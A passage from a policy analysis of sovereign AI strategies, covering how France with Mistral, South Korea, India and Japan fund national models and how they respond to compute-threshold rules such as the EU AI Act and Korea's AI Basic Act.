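The Act requires a developer to give notification when a model crosses the threshold, but not to ask permission, so the threshold is not a cap. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped found Mistral, said otherwise when he testified a day after Mensch. He told deputies that a developer must request an authorisation above a certain level of training compute (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). The Act does let the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model as a last resort, but that power would achieve little against an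 open-weight model such as Large 4.

### France against binding duties, 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models that others use to build their products.

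In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding duties of this kind. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Developers would publish standard descriptions of what their models could do and how they had tested them. They would face no penalties at first, but governments could introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications because the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself.

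The deal negotiators reached in December kept the binding duties and the stricter tier. It also kept a role for codes, which developers could use to show that they were complying with the law. A few days later, in Toulouse, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He said that Britain, which he considered level with France in AI, would have no such rules for foundation models, and that both countries were far behind the United States and China. France still joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024.

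Macron's complaint resembles the lock-in argument because he worried about France's position relative to its competitors. But the rule he attacked would not have stopped anyone from training a model, and it applied equally to American companies selling in Europe, so he can only have feared that the cost of complying would slow French developers down.

### How far Mistral drove the French position

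The timing gives some grounds for suspicion. In the first half of 2022, before Mistral existed, France chaired the EU governments' negotiations and circulated a draft that put some duties on general-purpose AI. O was digital minister until that May. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, which he advised on public affairs until February 2024. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which European executives attacked the Parliament's version of the Act. That September the French government appointed O and Mensch to its expert committee on generative AI. Two months later, the government took a position very close to Mistral's.

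The change is less clear than those dates suggest. A country that chairs the negotiations has to look for compromises, so the 2022 draft may be weak evidence of what France itself wanted. O told the inquiry that his views had not changed "d'un iota", and that the rules he objected to had entered the talks only in September 2023. That date is too late, since the Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June, but the dispute over a stricter tier for the most powerful models did take place in the autumn.

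O objected that the Act regulates models by their power, whatever people use them for. A model that studies clouds for the weather service can face the same duties as one that advises children. He said he would accept heavy obligations for risky uses, or for companies with very many users. He also regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, which would apply to the education company he now runs. That makes it harder to dismiss his views as cover for his financial interests, although he spoke more than two years after the negotiations, when he no longer worked for Mistral.

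Mistral also had less immediately at stake than the dispute suggested. The one model it had released by November 2023 had about 7 billion parameters. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so that model would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than any developer was using. The strictest duties would at first have fallen on American competitors. Mistral did intend to build much larger models, but by 2026 its compliance costs were still modest. Mensch told the deputies that five of Mistral's 1,000 employees worked on compliance with all regulation, which he found tiresome but manageable. He and O both said that the rules do more harm to new companies, which cannot spread the cost as easily.

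Mistral cannot account for the whole coalition either. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, with similar complaints, but Italy had no comparable company to protect and signed anyway. The French government also had its own reasons, since it had spent years courting start-ups and investors and wanted a European alternative to American AI. Once it had made Mistral the centre of that policy, it had little reason to distinguish the company's interest from the country's. Mistral had unusually good access to the government and almost certainly made its opposition firmer, but the known facts do not establish that France would have accepted binding duties without Mistral.

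The argument about a European alternative soon looked weaker. In February 2024, weeks after the governments approved the Act, Mistral released its most powerful model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions to a European champion that was now helping an American company. The investment was a small fraction of what Mistral has raised since, so it does not prove that Microsoft was behind the earlier lobbying.

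### Signing the code and asking for delay

In early July 2025, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, and dozens of other European executives asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act's main remaining obligations for two years, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and a week later published a code of practice explaining how developers can meet the obligations for general-purpose models. Mistral was nonetheless among the first to say it would sign. It accepted the whole code, including the chapter on safety and security, which only developers of models with systemic risk need to follow. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

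Mistral may have signed because that was the easiest way to comply once delay was no longer possible. Signatories get a clearer idea of what the Commission expects, and a company that sells to banks and ministries gains from looking reliable. Its signature therefore shows that it can accept a reporting threshold, but is little evidence of whether it wanted one.

France also moved from opposing rules to asking for more time. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, it joined Germany in calling for a 12-month delay to the Act's high-risk rules. A week later, Macron made simplification the first of his three priorities for European action on AI, according to Science|Business. By then the Commission had proposed a longer delay to the high-risk rules but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. In May 2026, O and the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, were discussing the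 postponement as something that would happen.

This is hard to reconcile with France's argument in 2023 that Europe should regulate applications and leave the models alone. Two years later, the duties on models were in force, and France was asking to delay the rules on applications. A government that cared mainly about regulating applications rather than models would have defended the high-risk rules, as O did. France may have had practical reasons for seeking a delay, since the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Even so, its record from 2023 to 2025 fits a general wish to reduce the cost of regulation better than it fits either the principle in the joint paper or a fear of being locked into second place.

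### Mensch on danger and international rules

Mistral's view of the danger helps explain why it sees so little point in limits. On 28 May 2026 the company announced that it was working towards artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or surpass human intellectual abilities in every field. In AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), Mensch says there is "absolutely no sense" in the idea of such a system running amok, because Mistral always deploys its models where it can unplug them. That assurance does not cover an open-weight model like Large 4. It is also hard to reconcile with the code that Mistral signed, whose safety chapter requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

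He was similarly dismissive when a deputy asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Mensch accused an American competitor of marketing through fear and said such abilities had been rising steadily and predictably at every company, including his own. In the sum from the previous section, he puts *h*, the harm a cap would avert, close to zero. Someone with that view would oppose a cap even if his company had no prospect of reaching the frontier.

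Pope Leo XIV called for international regulation to curb the development of AI and warned against its use in war. When reporters asked Mensch about this, he said that "we're all for peace" but that Europe's rivals and adversaries were already using AI, so Europe needed its own capabilities, RTÉ reports. Mistral has a financial interest in that position, since defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue.

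In his reply, Mensch explained why he would not want Europe to disarm alone, but he did not say whether he would accept a rule that also bound Europe's adversaries and that inspectors could check. Such a rule is closer to what the Pope was asking for. Mensch also does not speak for the French state on this, since Macron called for global rules on AI in 2026.

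## South Korea: a state-run contest, then a bid for the frontier

South Korea writes its own AI law, so the government that pays for the country's models also sets the rules for them. It also steers its developers more closely than France does. France backed one existing company, whereas South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has run a contest since 2025 in which it sets the target, lends developers chips and decides which of them stay in. In 2026 the ministry concluded that the contest could not produce models that keep up with the frontier, and persuaded parliament to fund a much larger project.

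### How the contest works

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams for its Independent AI Foundation Model project, which the Korean press calls "Dokpamo". They were LG AI Research, part of the LG conglomerate; SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator; Naver Cloud, from the company behind its main search engine; NC AI, from a games developer; and Upstage, a start-up. Each had to build its own model, using chips and training data supplied by the state. At the end of each stage the ministry compares the models, drops one team and gives the remaining teams more chips. It planned four stages, with two teams left after the third. The target was a model that performed 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models.

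A contest suits a government that cannot tell in advance which company is best, but it leaves each company with fewer chips. In July 2026 each developer was receiving support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026) reports that each surviving team received 1,000 chips and 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) in the next stage. By comparison, Mistral used 4,000 chips for Large 4.

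The ministry eliminated two teams at the first evaluation in January 2026. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but one component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent. Many national programs do not clearly distinguish between models trained from scratch and adapted ones, but South Korea removed one of its biggest technology companies over this difference. The ministry then held a second-chance round to fill the empty place, and the start-up Motif Technologies won.

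### Why the best-scoring model lost

The ministry announced the second round's results on 18 August 2026. Motif was the team eliminated, although it had by far the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index. The index has since changed, so the teams' scores from that time are not comparable with the 26 that Large 4 received later.

| Team | Index score | Points earned from the index (of 25) | Share of the best American score | Result |
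|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 11.75 | 75% | eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | 59% | advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | 56% | advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | 49% | advanced |

The leading American models scored between 61 and 63. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) calculates that a team needed more than 57 to meet the 95 per cent target. Ninety-five per cent of the top score, 63, would be about 60. No team came close to either figure, and the three that advanced scored lower than the one that left.

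Motif's lead on the index made little difference because of how the ministry weighted the scores. Each team could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert evaluation and 25 for user evaluation. The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so each index point was worth a quarter of a point in the contest, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4 points.

The user scores alone could outweigh that. A group of 49 people who use AI professionally awarded up to 15 points, and 184 members of the public awarded up to 10. The gap between the best and worst teams was 5.0 points among users, 4.0 on benchmarks and 2.4 among experts. If LG came first with users and Motif last, LG's advantage among users was one point larger than its whole deficit.

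The other benchmark tests probably did little to separate the teams. The four teams averaged 22.5 of the 40 benchmark points, about 9.4 of which came from the index. The remaining 13.1 or so came from the other tests, close to their maximum of 15.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, said that Motif was technically outstanding but weaker than its rivals on usability and applicability. The evaluators had credited Upstage with running its model on Korean-made chips and building it into online services. SK Telecom had supplied a model for defence, and LG had collaborated with international organisations and worked on safe and trustworthy AI. Motif's achievement was more technical, since it had designed its own architecture and much of its training software.

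Kim argues that the result rewarded scale because the ministry was looking for companies able to grow into frontier developers. LG had more than tripled its model to 750 billion parameters, while Motif 3 has 314 billion. The scores fit that explanation poorly. Expert judges might reward a company for its potential, but their scores varied least, and members of the public trying out a chatbot have no reason to care how many parameters it has. Money Today attributes the outcome to the users, which fits the published gaps better.

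The ministry has not published each team's scores, so nobody outside it can settle the matter. That is awkward for Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, who ran LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025. Nothing public suggests that he influenced the result, but publishing the scores would let others check.

The contest therefore had two aims. Its target was a level of performance, but three-quarters of the marks came from something other than the main measure of performance, so a team could improve its chances of survival without getting closer to the frontier. There is a reasonable case for marking this way, because developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, and a national model that nobody wants to use is a poor return on public money. But the government dropped the team that had come closest to the leaders, which suggests that catching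 them was not its top priority.

The third evaluation, which will reduce the three teams to two, has not taken place. In August the ministry expected to hold it at the end of 2026, but by October it had moved it to February 2027.

### A model "almost like nuclear weapons"

The ministry had started to doubt the contest before the August results. At a press conference on 20 July 2026, Bae predicted that governments would try harder to control frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons." He noted that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones and that China might do the same. MLex's *South Korea weighs frontier AI project amid fears of tighter global controls* also links the project to worries about access.

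Governments have responded to nuclear weapons both by building them and by agreeing to limit them, but Bae drew only the first lesson. He was talking about who would be allowed to use the strongest models and said little about the danger of the models themselves. In the sum from the second section, his remark is a reason to put a high value on *V*, what a frontier model of its own would be worth to South Korea, but it has little bearing on *h*, the harm that a cap might prevent.

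He also estimated that a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and that the hardware would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). The chip count is 14 to 20 times what each contestant was then getting. The cost estimate leaves out data, staff and electricity. Bae said he was still trying to persuade the finance officials and that nothing was settled. In the meantime, the ministry would train existing Korean models further to find security weaknesses and use the result in the public sector before the end of the year.

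When Ryu presented the contest results a month later, he said companies agreed that the existing format was not enough to keep pace with the leaders. The ministry was considering whether to concentrate its chips on one team instead of dividing them among several.

In the budget proposal of 1 September, the ministry requested 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model in 2027, citing national security and global competitiveness. The request consists of 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class chips, 800 billion for a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion for recruiting talent (강, 2026, *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*).

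The money comes from a new Future Response Fund, according to *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (Joo, 2026). The fund takes in the extra tax revenue from South Korea's semiconductor industry, which has been earning far more than usual. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, so the AI leaders' spending on data centres is helping to pay for South Korea's attempt to catch up with them.

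### Who will build it, and how good it has to be

The ministry first planned to give the frontier project to the last two teams in the contest. Bae told parliament on 23 October that a jump from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have exposed the ministry to accusations of favouring particular companies, 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reports. The ministry therefore decided to hold a separate tender open to other companies as well, and to buy shares in the winner instead of giving it a grant.

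This did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker. He said the project would combine 5 trillion won from the state with 11 trillion from private investors. He feared that a company with 16 trillion won of capital would have a monopoly, and that the government would pressure businesses to invest. He also complained that the ministry had not handed over documents showing how it made the decision. Bae replied that some of the meetings had no minutes. He described the project as too important to the economy to fail. That is a good reason to choose the company carefully, but it could also make it hard to stop funding one that falls behind.

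In October, the ministry had still not fixed the selection criteria, decided whether to set up a new company or seriously considered admitting foreign investors, Ryu told reporters. He said the survivors of the contest might get some preference, but he did not want concern for them to distort the choice.

Asked whether South Korea was aiming too high, Ryu said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies that have much more capital. But he thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and a matching private investment, the country could get close to China's best open models. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, gives his answers in full, and Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes the same aim.

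The "frontier" project therefore aims below the frontier, since China's open models are behind the best American ones. Ryu's answer is close to an official admission that *p*, South Korea's chance of reaching the frontier, is low. That answer is more believable than Bae's talk of matching Mythos, because ministers asking for money have an obvious reason to sound ambitious.

It also affects which limits South Korea should object to. A common cap at the level of today's best American models would still allow everything Ryu hopes to build, whereas a freeze would make the new project pointless.

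### What parliament gave

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It provides 4.6 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, for chips, data and talent to start work on a Korean model that would rank among the world's best, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The ministry got all or nearly all of what it had requested, which Korean newspapers had rounded to either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won. Its total AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, about 85 per cent more than in 2026.

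The parties had argued over where the money should come from. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the main opposition party wanted to use the extra semiconductor taxes to repay government debt. In the compromise, parliament cut the Future Response Fund's spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*), but left funding for the frontier model almost unchanged. This suggests broad support in parliament, although a vote on the whole budget is only a rough measure of support for one item.

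The ministry planned to open the tender as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027, when the third evaluation ends (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The contest will continue alongside the new project, with more emphasis on industry-specific models.

The state also intends to be a customer for Korean models. It set aside 250 billion won for a service that will give the public chatbots and agents running on them. An official quoted in 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* expects it to handle 10 million users a day. In 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, Koh Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warned that a government that builds its own chatbots could crowd out private companies. He wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean services, so that start-ups can show other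 customers a record of sales.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a law with special duties for the most powerful models. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it covers other matters, such as labels on AI-generated images and safeguards for AI in hiring or health care. According to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes the industry.

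The duties for powerful models start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the European threshold. According to the law firm Cooley, the developer of such a model may have to adopt a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the ministry on what it has done. This is a reporting threshold, as in Europe, because the developer does not need permission to train the model.

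Compute alone may not bring a model under these duties. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists two more criteria: the model uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could broadly affect people's fundamental rights. Both criteria leave the ministry room for judgment, and Lee considers the standard for powerful models unclear.

The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which is less than a tenth of what the ministry budgeted for a single Vera Rubin chip. The European Union's ceiling is at least €15 million. Cooley's list of finable South Korean offences includes refusing an inspection and disobeying a ministry order, but not simply failing to write a risk plan. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

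The ministry is also holding off on most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Companies had lobbied for more time. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply, and one lawmaker proposed waiting until 2029. In November 2026 the government announced it would adjust the Act to support innovation by companies.

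The safety duties almost certainly don't apply to any of the models in the contest. Under the assumptions used earlier for Large 4, a team that trained for four months on 1,000 chips would reach just under 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. A team could add its own chips, but reaching the threshold would take more than ten times the state's supply. The Act also covers foreign companies that serve South Korean users, and xAI's Grok 4 used about five times the threshold amount of compute. For now, any burden from these duties falls on foreign developers.

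### Does South Korea accept frontier rules?

One could take the Act as proof that a near-frontier state will accept rules on frontier AI. The government knew its own plans when it wrote the threshold, since it published the draft decree in September 2025, a month after starting a contest to come within 5 per cent of the leaders. A team that met this target might well have had to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea had also set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, before it passed the Act.

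The more sceptical explanation is that South Korea accepted rules that do not yet apply to its own developers. The high threshold, the tiny fines and the delay all support this. The duties are about as light as a government worried about holding back its companies could have made them.

France's behaviour in 2023 complicates the sceptical explanation, because it opposed binding duties even though Mistral was far from being subject to the strictest of them. A government therefore won't necessarily accept a rule just because its developers fall outside it. The consequences of breaking the rule, and who enforces it, probably matter more. In South Korea the same ministry promotes the industry, funds the models and supervises their safety, so Korean developers have less to fear from it than Mistral has from the European Commission.

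The evidence favours a narrower conclusion than either explanation, namely that South Korea accepts a duty to assess and report when the duty is light and its own officials are in charge. This is of limited use for testing the lock-in argument, which predicts that states just behind the leaders will hardly object to a reporting threshold. The Act would look much the same whether the government feared a freeze or had never thought about one.

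The frontier project may soon provide a better test of whether South Korea accepts frontier rules, because it could produce the first South Korean model above the threshold. With 10,000 chips, the same four months of training would amount to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if the Vera Rubin chips were no faster than Mistral's older ones. By then the first year of leniency will be over, unless the ministry extends it, and the state will own shares in the company that its ministry has to supervise. The case that South Korea accepts frontier rules will be much stronger if the government keeps the threshold and enforces the duties against that company, but the sceptics will be proved right if it raises the threshold or extends the leniency just as its own model arrives.

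## India and Japan: subsidised computing for domestic developers

India and Japan started by helping many developers at once, whereas South Korea gives chips to a handful of companies and eliminates them one at a time. Each government pays part of a developer's computing bill, and the developer proposes what to build. This approach has produced many small or specialised models. Both countries have since made larger commitments as well, India to a university consortium and Japan to a new company with 44 investors. Neither country has a law specifically for the most powerful models, not even one that requires reporting.

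### How an Indian developer gets its chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.1 billion) over five years. South Korea's parliament approved three times as much for one year of its frontier project. The Indian budget also has to pay for datasets, training courses, start-up finance and safety research. The prime minister's website, narendramodi.in, lists the mission's seven components and gives the original computing target as 10,000 chips.

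The Mission soon passed that target. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), reports a pool of more than 38,000 high-end chips. Start-ups, researchers and public institutions can rent them for 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, which PIB says is nearly a third of the average price worldwide.

Private companies own the chips, which they buy from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and others. They bid to rent them out through the Mission, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) names Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta among the 14 successful bidders. After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged nearly 115 rupees an hour, and the lowest for an H100 was around 140. A user who pays 65 rupees an hour for an average chip therefore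 gets a subsidy of about 50 rupees, or a little over 40 per cent.

A team that wants to build a national model has to win a separate competition. More than 500 teams sent in proposals, and the government first chose four start-ups, then added eight more teams in September 2025. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The developers keep the intellectual property. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) says the state supports up to 25 per cent of a start-up's compute costs through a mix of grants and equity, so it can own shares in the companies it helps.

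The grants vary widely in size. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) reports that BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, received 988.6 crore rupees (about $110 million) for a model of up to a trillion parameters. Fractal Analytics received 34.58 crore for a reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters, and Tech Mahindra received 1.06 crore (about $120,000) for an 8-billion-parameter model that handles Hindi dialects. Other teams are working on brain-signal analysis and materials discovery.

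### More chips than users

The scheme was slow to reach the model builders. In September 2025 the government said it had deployed 38,000 chips, but only two of the 12 teams had received subsidised access to any. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, was aiming for 50,000 by the end of that year, but PIB's figure the following February was still 38,000.

By October 2026 the providers' problem was weak demand. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. Parliamentary figures also suggest that demand is small outside the largest model builders. The government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days. That total probably excludes the largest builders, since BharatGen's grant alone would buy some 70 million hours on H100s at 140 rupees an hour.

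The ministry is responding in two ways. It plans to encourage the providers to sell chip time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, which would be higher than the subsidised ones. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, it will buy five years of chip time itself and hand it out as people apply. This protects the providers if too few people apply, but the state will then have paid for idle chips.

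India's pool of 38,000 chips is also much less useful for training than a single cluster of that size. Training one big model takes thousands of chips in one place with very fast links between them, and India's are spread over 14 or 15 companies. PIB describes plans for a separate national cluster for strategic uses, but at 3,000 chips it would be smaller than the one Mistral used to train Large 4.

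In *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, technology consultant Vish Nandlall says India's scheme rests on the belief that subsidised access eventually becomes capability. He objects that a country that subsidises access to foreign chips has not gained control of anything scarce. He is right about the chips, since India will need foreign suppliers for the next generation too. Whether access can turn into skill is a separate question, and India has at least one encouraging case.

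### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, was the first team the government chose, and it got 4,096 H100s for six months. It had adapted its earlier model, Sarvam-M, from one of Mistral's. It used the Mission's chips to train two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and published their weights in 2026. The subsidy therefore gave an Indian company experience in training models of this size from scratch, which few companies outside the United States and China have done. The larger model is only a fifth the size of SK Telecom's A.X K1.

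Much of the praise for the Indian models comes from the people who built or paid for them. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* reports the ministry's statement to parliament that BharatGen's Param2 model supports 22 Indian languages and is strong in coding, reasoning and mathematics. The ministry sponsors BharatGen, so this is much weaker evidence than Artificial Analysis' scores for Mistral and the Korean teams. CNAS, which is independent, described all the sovereign models trained from scratch as far behind the frontier.

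A general index would also miss part of what India is paying for, because it measures skills such as coding and scientific reasoning, mostly in English. A model could do badly on these and still be the best available for a farmer who wants to ask a question aloud in Maithili. India needs tests of such uses, run by someone other than the developers, to find out whether its cheaper grants were worth making.

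The trillion-parameter plan is different, because only a government that wants a strong general model would pay for a model that large. It would be nearly 60 times larger than BharatGen's Param2, which has 17 billion parameters. The plan is still more realistic than Param2's size suggests, because BharatGen may have enough money. If it spent its whole grant on H100s at the bid price, it could run about 8,000 of them for a year. Under the assumptions used earlier for Large 4, that is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times Large 4's training compute. However, some of the grant must go on staff and data, and finding 8,000 connected chips in India would be hard.

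Vaishnaw seems undecided between large models and small ones. When he announced BharatGen's selection, he said a trillion-parameter model needed "massive resources" and that India should keep adding chips. At the same event he argued that models built for one sector would be more effective than "large omnibus models", and that India needed a thousand small ones. He has since promised a second phase of the Mission, with more emphasis on research and adoption. In October 2026 the ministry was still buying chip time under the first phase.

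### What India's guidelines say about binding rules

The IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights cover many of the harms. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. The guidelines recommend that companies make voluntary commitments, and propose a group of officials to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise that group, and a national database of AI incidents.

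The guidelines list loss of control over AI systems as a risk, alongside discrimination and malicious use, and their long-term plan allows for new laws as risks and capabilities change. But they set no compute threshold, so a developer in India could train a model ten times the size of Grok 4 without having to tell the government.

India has gone much further when it saw a political problem at home. On 1 March 2024, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. A general election was approaching, and days earlier Google's chatbot had given an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could impose such a duty. Start-ups and investors protested, a minister said the advisory was not meant for start-ups, and the ministry dropped the requirement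 within two weeks.

For those two weeks, India formally had a stricter rule than the European AI Act, which requires notification but not permission. The ministry was worried about what chatbots might tell voters, not about training compute. Opponents complained about delay and paperwork for small companies. The episode is weak evidence of how India would react to a cap on frontier models, but it does show that the government has no objection in principle to deciding which models people may use.

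### GENIAC: half the bill for six months

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has run a similar scheme, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), since February 2024. NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, administers it. The first three cycles ran from February to August 2024, October 2024 to April 2025, and August 2025 to March 2026, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). In June 2026, the ministry chose 16 projects for the fourth cycle.

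NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), the call for the third cycle, gave applicants eight weeks to submit a proposal. METI and then NEDO screened the proposals, and a NEDO committee made the final choice within about two months of the deadline. The winners then had roughly six months to train their models.

The grant pays half of a large company's computing costs, or two-thirds for a small company or a university. It pays the same share of their spending on outside help with preparing data, but nothing towards their own staff. Total funding for the third cycle was capped at ¥10 billion. METI chose 24 projects, so the average grant was at most about ¥417 million, or under $3 million.

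Each applicant has to set measurable targets, such as benchmark scores, which the reviewers judge for difficulty and realism. The reviewers also consider how large a market the model could win. They give credit to developers who publish their models and data, but do not require it, and they award extra points to companies that promise to raise wages. NEDO can revise or stop a project midway. For five years after the project ends, the company has to report on its efforts to commercialise the result, and if it earns money from the model, NEDO may ask for some or all of the grant back.

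Japan does not require developers to use domestic computing. Applicants state on the form which cloud provider they plan to use and, if it bills in a foreign currency, what exchange rate they have assumed. A foreign company's Japanese subsidiary can apply if it commits to developing models in Japan for the long term. METI is using the scheme to build expertise in Japan and seems to care less about who owns the machines or the companies.

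Most of the resulting models are specialised. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* lists models for the anime industry, pharmaceutical companies and reading irregular paper forms. In a much more ambitious early project, a subsidiary of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, won support for models with 100 billion and one trillion parameters. It released the smaller one, PLaMo-100B, in 2024.

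GENIAC has spread skills widely, but six months and a few million dollars are not enough to build a strong general model, so developers of specialised models tend to start from someone else's. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a summary of the larger project that followed, describes Japan's specialised models as dependent on foreign ones and warns that this could widen the country's deficit in digital trade and leave it without a secure supply.

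The official target for the new project also suggests that GENIAC had not given Japan a model that matched the basic performance of the open models its companies already used. At a briefing in February 2026, two years after GENIAC began, METI and NEDO said that the first step would be to build such a model domestically (slides in NEDO's *公募説明会*, 2026). Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 is consistent with this, as it includes none from Japan.

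### A trillion yen for a model that runs robots

The new project is many times larger than GENIAC. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the government will provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years. It has committed ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) for the first year, and the rest depends on progress.

The recipient is Noetra, a company set up for the purpose. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists most of them, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the three largest banks and several AI developers. Engineers on loan from the members do much of the work. AIST, a national research institute, runs parallel basic research with universities in Japan and abroad.

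South Korea's opposition complained that the government's frontier project would create a monopoly with public money. Japan has largely avoided that argument by bringing most of the possible rivals into one company. But Fujitsu, Rakuten and Preferred Networks also develop their own models and may be reluctant to give a joint venture their best engineers or data. Japan will also have only one team to judge, so it can't identify the best of several as South Korea can with its contest.

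Noetra will start on rented machines in Japan. It plans to begin building its own site, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028. At the price South Korea expects to pay, those chips would cost around $6.5 billion, if both countries count chips in the same way. That is slightly more than the Japanese government's entire offer, so Noetra's investors will probably have to contribute a great deal.

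Noetra plans to begin releasing a language and reasoning model in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. By fiscal 2028 it aims to have a model that handles text, images, video and sound together. Its goal for 2030 is a model that understands physical space well enough to run robots, vehicles and factory lines. Japan hopes to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

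METI will reset the model's performance targets every year by comparing them with established global measures. This is sensible because a five-year target would be out of date within months. But it also lets the ministry, which decides whether progress is good enough to release more money, lower the targets if Noetra falls behind.

Noetra had no model to test when it launched in July 2026, so its chances depend on the project's design. Japan has one advantage over the other five states in that its manufacturers hold decades of data on how machines and workers behave, which American and Chinese developers cannot download from the internet. If companies share that data, Noetra could lead in factory robots even with a mediocre language model. NEDO plans to release the weights inside Japan before the project ends so that other companies can build on them.

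### A law without penalties

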